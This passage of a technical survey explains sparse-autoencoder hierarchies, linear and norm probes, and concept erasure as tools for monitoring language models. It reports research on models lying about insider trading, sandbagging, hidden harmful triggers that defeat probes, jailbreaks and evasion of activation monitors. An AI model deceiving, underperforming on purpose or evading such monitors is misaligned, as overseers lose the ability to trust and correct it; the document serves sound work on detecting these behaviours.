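The final subtraction either scales all three strengths by the same factor or sets them all to zero, so it can't switch off "harmful request" and leave "weapons" on. The first subtraction can switch off a child without its parent. But the parent may be only barely active, as in the last row, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss that case. The argument also assumes that strengths can be negative. In an SAE, a ReLU sets a negative parent to zero while its child stays on, so the penalty would encourage the rule but not guarantee it.

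The tree penalty also changes the incentive for absorption. Suppose a request for help with weapons produces an activation that is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "harmful" and one for "weapons". As with "short", the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 if the weapons direction tilts to cover both features and its latent fires alone. The tree penalty instead rises from 2.41 to 2.83, which discourages full absorption. Partial absorption still lowers the tree penalty. If the weapons direction takes over about 0.3 of the "harmful" feature, the penalty falls to 2.30, and the general "harmful" latent still fires, but at 0.69 instead of 1.

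Jenatton and colleagues applied the method to image denoising, image patches and topics in text documents, and had to fix the tree in advance. This requirement is a serious obstacle for anyone exploring an unfamiliar model. It may matter less for an overseer, who often starts from a written list of prohibited uses already divided into categories and subcategories.

### Nested prefixes

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, need no tree. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and choose several cut-off points. The first $m$ latents must rebuild the activation on their own for every cut-off $m$ in a list $\mathcal{M}$, so the main part of the loss is

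$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Early latents count in every term and so tend to learn widely useful features. Later latents count only in the larger reconstructions and can specialise.

In the weapons example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "harmful" latent but not the "weapons" latent. If the "harmful" latent fires, the smallest dictionary leaves out only the weapons part and has a squared error of 1. If absorption stops that latent from firing, the error is 2. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption, even though the full dictionary's error is zero in both cases.

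The researchers saw this effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent and also a general latent for female words that still fired on "Lily".

The main test used a dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active latents per token.

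| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large reduction in absorption for a small loss of accuracy, although training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAE's quality held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other SAEs often got worse. It had no clear advantage on models trained only on board games. The result for first letters doesn't hold for every kind of concept. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, Matryoshka SAEs still had 46% mean absorption on word families.

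The same trade-off appears in synthetic data, where the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features better than the four other kinds of SAE tested, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Their lead shrank when few latents could be active, apparently because many latents never fired.

The nested loss discourages a specific latent from absorbing a general one only if the specific latent is in a later block. If both are in the same block, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so the incentive for absorption remains. Drawing the cut-offs at random during training would separate more pairs, but Bussmann and colleagues found that this did no better than fixed cut-offs on their benchmarks.

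### Feature hedging

Nesting also has a drawback, because the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has few latents by design. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, which they call *feature hedging*.

The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular features. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only the general feature, 10% contain both features, and the rest contain neither. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.100, all of it from the specific feature it misses. If the latent tilts 17° towards the specific feature, the error falls to 0.070. The tilted latent is a worse representation of either feature, but it reconstructs the data better. When the specific feature is more common, with 10% of inputs containing only the general feature and 30%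 containing both, the best tilt is 40°. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as the untilted one.

Hedging differs from absorption in four ways. It comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty, and it gets worse as the dictionary shrinks rather than as it grows. It changes both the encoder and the decoder, while absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction intact. It also requires only that two features correlate, not that one imply the other.

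How much this harms a monitor depends on the correlation. If the specific feature never occurs without the general one, the tilt only raises the latent's reading when both are present. If the features merely tend to occur together, the latent also activates when the second feature occurs alone, which can cause false alarms. In the toy experiments, a strong L1 penalty prevented this kind of hedging, but not the kind that arises when two features tend not to occur together. In that case, the latent picks up a negative component of the second feature, and its reading drops when both are present.

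To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the components that the new latents cover. In one test, a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages took over part of the direction of an existing latent for the "rel" attribute, which those links use. Hedging was most severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still present at 65,536. The smallest dictionary in the Gemma experiment by Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was most severe.

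Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one, so the two can partly cancel. The researchers gave each nested reconstruction its own weight. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the small dictionary gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, they weighted each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, so the smallest of five levels had about a third of the full dictionary's weight. This weighting beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on most benchmarks and kept absorption low. But the right weight depends on how often the features occur and how they correlate, so no single setting can balance every family of features.

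### Picking directions one at a time

A standard encoder computes all its latents at once. The *matching-pursuit SAE* of Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, computes them in sequence:

1. Start with the activation as the remainder.
2. Find the dictionary direction with the largest reading on the remainder.
3. Add that direction to the reconstruction, scaled by its reading, and subtract the same vector from the remainder.
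4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next direction must capture something new. This suits a hierarchy in which general directions are perpendicular to specific ones but directions on the same level overlap, as earlier work had reported in language models. Extra steps never increase the reconstruction error, so users can change the number of active latents without retraining.

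The test used 20 artificial concepts, with 11 general concepts and three specific concepts under each of three general ones. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but wrongly made directions within a level point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relationships both between and within levels, as long as the overlap within a level was not too high. On four vision models, it also explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

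The method did much worse on absorption in a language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best but had clearly more absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't show that the general latents are intact. This may be because always taking the largest reading favours merged directions. For the activation $(1, 1)$, the two axes each give a reading of 1, but a diagonal direction gives 1.41 and leaves no remainder. If training produces the diagonal, the algorithm will choose it first and never use the two separate features.

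### Learned links between parents and children

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which general latent each specific latent belongs to. Researchers usually infer the links afterwards by looking for latents that fire only when another one does. Cao and colleagues show that this is unreliable. A latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, so the test counted the political latent as its child. Latents that fire on a large share of tokens seem to be parents of almost every other latent.

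Their *Tree SAE* builds the links into the architecture. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. Three mechanisms then shape training:

- A gate sets a latent to zero unless its parent is active.
- As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer together with the earlier ones has to rebuild the activation, which pushes parents towards directions that help to represent their children's concepts.
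- Every few thousand steps, the algorithm takes latents that have stopped firing and assigns them to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

The comparison used 24,576 latents, 500 million training tokens and between 32 and 80 active latents per token. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. They also had many more valid parent-child pairs. A pair counted as valid if both directions were among the five closest to a probe trained on the child's concept. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. The main weakness of Tree SAEs is their rigid structure, which leaves many latents unused. In one test without reassignment, 8% of the latents in one layer never fired. Reassignment fixed that run, but Cao and colleagues still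 list unused latents as a limitation.

The gate switches off a specific latent whenever the general one is off, which guarantees that the general latent is on whenever a specific one is. If "harmful request" fails to fire on a weapons request, the gate switches off "weapons" too, and the overseer loses a signal that an ungated SAE might have provided. The general latent fires because of the reconstruction loss, not the gate. A low rate of contradictions between parents and children is therefore a poor measure of how many cases both latents miss.

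### When absorption persists

Theoretical work explains why absorption is hard to remove completely. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats many kinds of SAE as versions of one optimisation problem and proves that hierarchical concepts create partial minima where absorption occurs. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, so training can get stuck there even if a better dictionary exists.

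Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a hierarchy loses its specific latents instead. They also call this absorption, but here the children disappear into the parent, whereas Bussmann and colleagues measured gaps in the parent. In their model, each child direction is a shared unit vector plus a perpendicular detail of length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active at once. Encoding every child separately costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of one active latent. Encoding only the shared direction costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$, because it loses all the detail. The shared direction alone is cheaper once

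$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, this threshold is 0.375. In a Matryoshka SAE whose first latent has already learned the shared direction, each detail reduces the error by $\alpha^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the SAE drops the details when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. This second threshold is a heuristic and depends on what the first latent learns. If it holds, nesting protects the general alarm but loses subtle distinctions between kinds of case at a lower $\lambda$.

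The first formula matched an exact cost comparison in all 30 synthetic settings, and trained TopK SAEs matched it in 12 of 16. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. The researchers' preregistered measure should have correlated negatively with the predicted threshold, but the correlation was +0.41. They then developed a different measure, which gave the expected negative correlations on new word families (−0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another).

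Nesting may not be necessary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that a large enough ordinary SAE will recover both general and specific features if it can use a suitable number of latents at once. The researchers tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. With 512 latents, the best latent for inputs starting with "a" fired on 88 to 100% of cases in each of four subgroups. With 2,048, the best latent for "a" missed most inputs starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", which had latents of their own. In the largest SAEs, the general latent regained its coverage.

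The larger SAEs were also allowed up to 128 active latents instead of 32. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same allowance, the dip disappeared, so the limit of 32 seems to have been the main cause. This conflicts with Dalili and Mahdavi's results on GPT-2, where allowing more active latents did not reliably reduce absorption.

The theory's assumptions suggest one possible reason. Under absorption, the general latent fires at the general feature's strength minus a fraction of the specific feature's strength. When the specific feature is much stronger than the general one, this difference is negative. A ReLU can't output a negative value, so the reconstruction is no longer perfect. The theory assumes that such cases occur. In the earlier toy example with "short", both features always had strength 1, so absorption didn't make the reconstruction less accurate. The amount of absorption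 in an ordinary SAE may therefore depend on how the strengths of related features vary in the model under study.

### What a hierarchy offers an overseer

A hierarchy lets an overseer set an alarm on one general latent and then use its children to see which kind of case triggered it. Heavy absorption makes this impossible because the general latent fails to fire on many cases that specific latents cover, so the overseer would have to find and monitor every specific latent. In first-letter tasks, nesting removed most of these gaps, and a Tree SAE also lists each general latent's children.

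A latent for harmful requests could do worse than one for first letters. Nested training puts features first if they reduce reconstruction error on the training text, and harmful requests are rare in ordinary text. The general latent and its children might then all end up in the last and largest block, where nothing protects the general latent. Training on text with many harmful requests might help, and so might assigning the overseer's own categories to early latents. Either change would need testing on kinds of harmful request missing from the training data.

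A hierarchy doesn't solve the problem of circles and other irreducible features, because each latent still has only one direction. Seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle around the origin average to zero, so they have no shared direction for a parent latent to learn. If the circle's centre is away from the origin, a general "weekday" latent can learn that offset and detect that some day is present. The position on the circle still takes two coordinates, and child latents with one direction each would divide the circle into arcs, as the latents of an ordinary SAE do.

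*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a hierarchy with subspaces. The top level is a small SAE whose latents detect general concepts such as "dog". Each of these latents has its own small autoencoder, which works in a low-dimensional subspace and is active only when the general latent is. The design follows earlier findings that language models represent membership in a category as a direction, and the category's members, such as dog breeds, as points in a subspace. The small autoencoders' latents are still single directions, but an overseer could ignore them and read the coordinates in the subspace directly. For weekdays, the general latent would indicate that a day is present, and the position in the subspace would show which one.

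## Monitoring with one direction or with a subspace

Learned groups and hierarchies give an overseer candidate directions and subspaces for a concept. Monitors that papers describe as "using a subspace" can compute their scores in two quite different ways.

### Three kinds of monitor

A *full linear probe* learns a weight for every entry of the activation. A *restricted linear probe* projects the activation onto a chosen subspace and learns a weight for each of the projection's few coordinates. A *norm monitor* also projects the activation onto a subspace, but its score is the length of the projection or some other non-linear function of it.

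A linear probe ends up with one direction, whether or not it is restricted to a subspace. The subspace matters only during training, when it limits the directions a restricted probe can learn. A norm monitor uses every dimension of its subspace each time it scores an activation.

If positive cases lie evenly around a circle and negative cases sit at its centre, the two classes have the same average and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But distance from the centre, measured in the circle's plane, separates them perfectly.

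An overseer can also build a non-linear monitor from several linear probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) places 16 probes at one layer and flags a token if any of them fires. The researchers used the probes' scores to train models to be less harmful, and a single linear probe worked about as well for this as 16 probes with non-linear inputs.

### What extra dimensions cost

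Suppose readings from harmless inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along every direction. A harmful input adds a vector of length 3, and the overseer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs.

Along the vector's own direction, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless inputs. Harmful readings centre on 3, and 75% of them exceed the threshold. A monitor that instead measures the reading's length in a plane containing the vector needs a threshold of 3.03 to keep the same 1% rate, because noise in either dimension can lengthen the reading. In 16 dimensions, noise alone produces a length of about 4, so the threshold rises to 5.66, which is above the typical harmful input's length of about 5.

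| Monitor | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|
| Correct direction | 75% |
| Correct direction, ignoring the sign | 66% |
| Norm over 2 dimensions | 55% |
| Norm over 16 dimensions | 19% |
| Norm over 4,096 dimensions | 1.3% |
| Direction at right angles to the signal | 1% |

A single direction catches more than the two-dimensional norm as long as it lies within 35° of the signal, and more than the 16-dimensional norm within 61°.

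The plane is better when the signal's direction varies from one input to the next. If the signal is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, a fixed direction catches 20% of cases on average, while the norm still catches 55%. A monitor can also check both ends of two perpendicular axes and raise an alarm if any of the four readings is high. This catches 43 to 58% of cases, depending on where the signal points.

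Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A norm monitor should therefore divide the reading along each direction by its usual spread, or the noisiest direction will dominate the score. Training a linear probe accounts for these differences automatically.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the example favours a single direction if the overseer can find a good one, but finding one is often the hard part. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes for high-stakes conversations. Their AUROCs were between 0.885 and 0.996 on data like their training data, but each fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different dataset. The most accurate probe on familiar data, which learned how much weight to give each token, fell to 0.755, slightly below a simple logistic regression on the average activation (0.774).

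### Choosing a subspace for a deception probe

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether restricting a probe to the right subspace would help it transfer to new data. They trained logistic regressions on activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of each response. The training set contained 231 responses, 172 of them deceptive, from roleplaying scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie.

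They tested the probes on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit using insider information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden this, and the user asks it to confirm that it didn't use any insider information. In Sandbagging, the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks.

Probes on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes that used only the top 100 principal components of the roleplaying activations, and were trained on labelled examples from each new dataset, had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained enough information to do better, but the original probe had learned a direction that worked for roleplaying and transferred poorly to the other datasets. This can easily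 happen with only 231 examples, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can separate that many points perfectly under almost any labelling.

The researchers then searched for components that transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They always fitted the probe's weights on roleplaying data. The search selected an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging, and the resulting probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the new data.

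This search chose the components using labels from the new dataset, although the AUROC comes from held-out examples. An overseer facing an unknown kind of deception has no such labels, so the result is an upper bound on what selection can achieve. Simpler selection rules did not work reliably. Choosing the components with the most variance matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, and choosing those the roleplaying probe relied on most was no better than using the full activation. Even ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the new dataset did worse than guessing on Sandbagging.

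A selection method without target labels did better. For each of the 100 components, the researchers gave a language model the eight roleplaying examples with the highest readings and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two sets differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

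| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying data, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Roleplaying data, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Roleplaying data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components from their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the label-guided search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. Insider Trading Confirm left too little room for improvement to distinguish the methods. On all three datasets, a probe on the 81 rejected components did worse than one on the 19 selected.

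Calling the selected components "the deception subspace" would overstate what the search found. When the researchers ran the search on each full dataset, the two insider-trading tasks had no selected components in common, even though both involve the same kind of lie. One component selected for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging contrasted denial or deflection with giving details, which could plausibly apply to many lies. But some choices look accidental, such as a component that contrasted language about medical leave with language about project status.

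The final probe is also linear, so the study supports restricting what a probe can learn rather than reading several dimensions at once. It covers only one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also did not ablate the components to check whether the model uses them.

### Persona coordinates

A subspace can also come from data other than the probe's training set. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built subspaces from characters that a model can play. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions about what to disclose, such as whether to mention past problems when handing over a project. It answered as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a "plausible denier", and as seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker.

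The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. The first principal component of these vectors cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant was close to the honest group. The researchers built a second set of components for sycophancy from characters such as a flatterer and a sceptic.

They then used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets to compare probes on full activations with probes on the first three persona components. The persona probes transferred better for most pairs of training and test datasets, and many of the gains came where the full-activation probes had transferred poorly. Some persona probes did worse than the full-activation probes on new examples from their own training dataset. This loss is acceptable for a monitor that has to handle unfamiliar cases, since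 keeping only three components inevitably discards some cues that work only in one dataset.

Several dimensions may not have been necessary, because the deception results show gains from the first component alone. Training on a single coordinate sets only a sign, a scale and an offset, and only the sign affects AUROC, so that improvement must come from a better direction.

The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, which fits the earlier evidence that sycophancy consists of several features. Persona components improved transfer between the clusters, and components from a combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. The evidence is thin because the study used only two Llama models and some of its test sets were tiny, with as few as 22 examples.

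### How many labels a probe needs

Both studies used at most a few hundred labelled training examples, and a larger training set may reduce the need to restrict a probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. They built pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and a false one about the same person. This made it harder for a probe to succeed by relying on vocabulary.

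They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. For a probe that reads every layer, trained to tell true from false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, the error followed

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards a floor $E(N)$ that is lower for larger models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. The formula was off by 0.03 on average.

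Wu and Wei also tested a probe that reads only one layer at the last token. In a 7B model, this probe has 3,584 weights, compared with 100,352 for the all-layer probe. The small probe approached its best performance with fewer labels, but the large one overtook it when labels were plentiful. The two probes also combine tokens differently, so this is only an indirect test of dimension. Still, the result is consistent with the deception results, where the full activation contained the necessary information but a few hundred examples were too few to find a direction that transferred.

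### Non-linear probes on harmful requests

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison of a norm monitor with a linear probe, in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They trained monitors to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts, many written to get around safeguards. Each monitor's input was the activation averaged over the prompt's tokens.

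One of their baselines, the bilinear probe, computes $h^\top A^\top A h$ for a learned matrix $A$. This equals $\lVert Ah \rVert^2$, the squared length of $h$'s component in a learned subspace of up to 64 dimensions, with some dimensions weighted more than others. The researchers also tested a small MLP and their own polynomial probe, which adds terms of the form $\lambda (u^\top h)^k$ to an ordinary linear score, where each $u$ is a learned vector and $k$ runs from 2 to 5.

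The table gives F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Linear | Squared norm | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The squared norm scored 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than the linear probe on three models and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. The polynomial probe was never worse than the linear one, but on Qwen3 the two were practically equal. Gains were larger, up to 10% in accuracy, for particular categories of harm in some models.

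All these differences are small compared with the drop from validation data to test data. The linear probe on Gemma 3 scored 97.8 on validation prompts, almost ten points above its test score. On Qwen3, using the squared norm raised the validation score by 1.3 points but lowered the test score, so some of what the probe learned through its extra flexibility did not generalize to the test data.

Because the polynomial probe extends a linear probe, a monitor can stop after the linear score when the answer is clear and compute the other terms only for doubtful prompts. Oldfield and colleagues found that this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using little more compute than the linear probe. They did not study small training sets, where they expect non-linear probes to need stronger safeguards against overfitting.

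There is also a theoretical limit to what flexible probes can detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that works like a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. A non-linear probe could memorise the training examples but would do no better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst case, and according to the paper, non-linear probes may still succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler.

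None of these experiments tests a group learned with group sparsity. SASA's groups were better than SAE latents at predicting which weekday or month a text mentioned, but detecting a harmful request is a different task. Nobody seems to have compared the norm of a learned group with an ordinary linear probe on a safety-relevant concept.

### SAE latents as inputs to a probe

Training probes on SAE latents is another way to restrict what a monitor can learn. The usual method is to select the latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples, then train a logistic regression on them. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental cues, although absorption can cause any one latent to miss some examples of its concept.

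Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE probes with five methods that use the activations directly, including logistic regression, regression on principal components and small neural networks. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they selected the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options. With SAE probes included, they selected one for 14 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes were no more useful when the researchers reduced the number of labels, unbalanced the classes or corrupted some labels.

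They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion for harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new data. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set, and one on about 20 latents fit it but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activation,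 so the SAE had lost some relevant information. Further SAE training on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) report a more favourable result from OpenAI in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They took each latent's highest activation in the text and trained a probe on the 1,000 most informative latents. On a version of ChatGPT-4o, this probe beat one trained on the last token's activation at detecting harassment, violence and factual errors, but it generalised worse in two of four tests on new languages or conversation formats.

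Part of the advantage may come from using every token in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes at the last token only, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token, through a learned weighting.

SAE latents look more useful when the overseer has no harmful examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained anomaly detectors only on safe inputs. Switching one detector from raw activations to SAE latents raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Without harmful examples, there is no obvious way to choose a single direction, so a monitor has to look for unusual activity across many directions.

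### Probes in deployed systems

When probes monitor real traffic, how they combine scores across tokens can matter more than how many dimensions they read at each token. Kramár and colleagues compared monitors that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The simplest was a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens. If only 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the harmful request, they carry 1/9,000 of the weight in that average.

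The alternatives included a linear probe that outputs the highest value of a moving average, and attention probes, which pass activations through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. The probe selected for further study uses learned weights to compute an average over each window of ten tokens, then outputs the highest average. In the table, overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

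| Monitor | Overall error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest window | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The two linear probes both read one direction at each token. Changing only how they combined the scores cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but caused many more false alarms. The windowed attention probe avoided most of the misses and false alarms, but it changes several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much its non-linear part contributed. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked and missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

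A probe can decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic's system works similarly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and reads a single direction in it. Training penalises the probe most for errors on the tokens it scores as most harmful, so it doesn't have to give high scores to harmless text that precedes a harmful passage. If the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines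 the conversation, and the system combines that model's score with the probe's.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the combination works because the probe was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and their mistakes overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers. Using fewer layers consistently made the probe worse. Additional layers give training more dimensions from which to build a direction, while the probe stays linear at each token.

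Determined attackers can still evade monitors that read a model's activations, and so can models trained against a fixed monitor. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's full system. They found one serious vulnerability, and no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

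## Removing a concept: how many dimensions must go

A monitor can use one good direction and ignore the rest of the activation. Ablation is harder because it has to remove the concept everywhere a new probe or a later layer could recover it. How many dimensions this takes depends on how many values the concept has and on whether that probe or layer is linear.

Take the seven weekdays on a unit circle again, with Monday at angle zero. Ablating Monday's direction leaves each day with one coordinate in the circle's plane:

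| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

No two values are equal, so a later layer could still distinguish all seven days, although noise would cause errors more easily. Ablating the plane removes the distinction by putting all seven at the same point. If the days also have a component that goes around twice, like the one found for months, that component survives because it lies outside the plane. Because seven is odd, no two days would coincide on this second circle, so it alone would identify the day.

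Removing the single direction does stop a linear probe from detecting Monday. In the remaining coordinate, Monday sits at 0 and the other six days average 0, so the probe has no difference in averages to use and can do no better than chance. A non-linear probe that checks whether the value is between −0.2 and 0.2 still identifies Monday every time.

### What it takes to defeat linear readers

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear probes for a concept fail if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The activations then *linearly guard* the concept, meaning that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (including the one used in logistic regression).

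One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, always guessing the predictor's output at that average does at least as well as using the predictor. The other half shows that if the averages differ, logistic regression can always improve on a constant guess.

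By the theorem, removing a concept with two values means removing one direction, the difference between its two average activations. A concept with $k$ values requires removing at most $k-1$ dimensions. The seven days of the week could require six, but their averages lie on a circle in one plane, so removing two is enough.

Ordinary ablation along the difference in means already achieves linear guardedness. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

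$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, meaning that it rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes this. $P$ projects onto the subspace that correlates with the concept after whitening. For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top (h-\mu)}{v^\top d}\, d, \qquad v = \Sigma^{-1} d,$$

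where $d$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE reads along $v$, which gives less weight to noisy directions, as a trained probe does, but it subtracts along $d$. This is the same distinction as in the "cat" and "happy" example, where one vector extracts a feature and another represents it.

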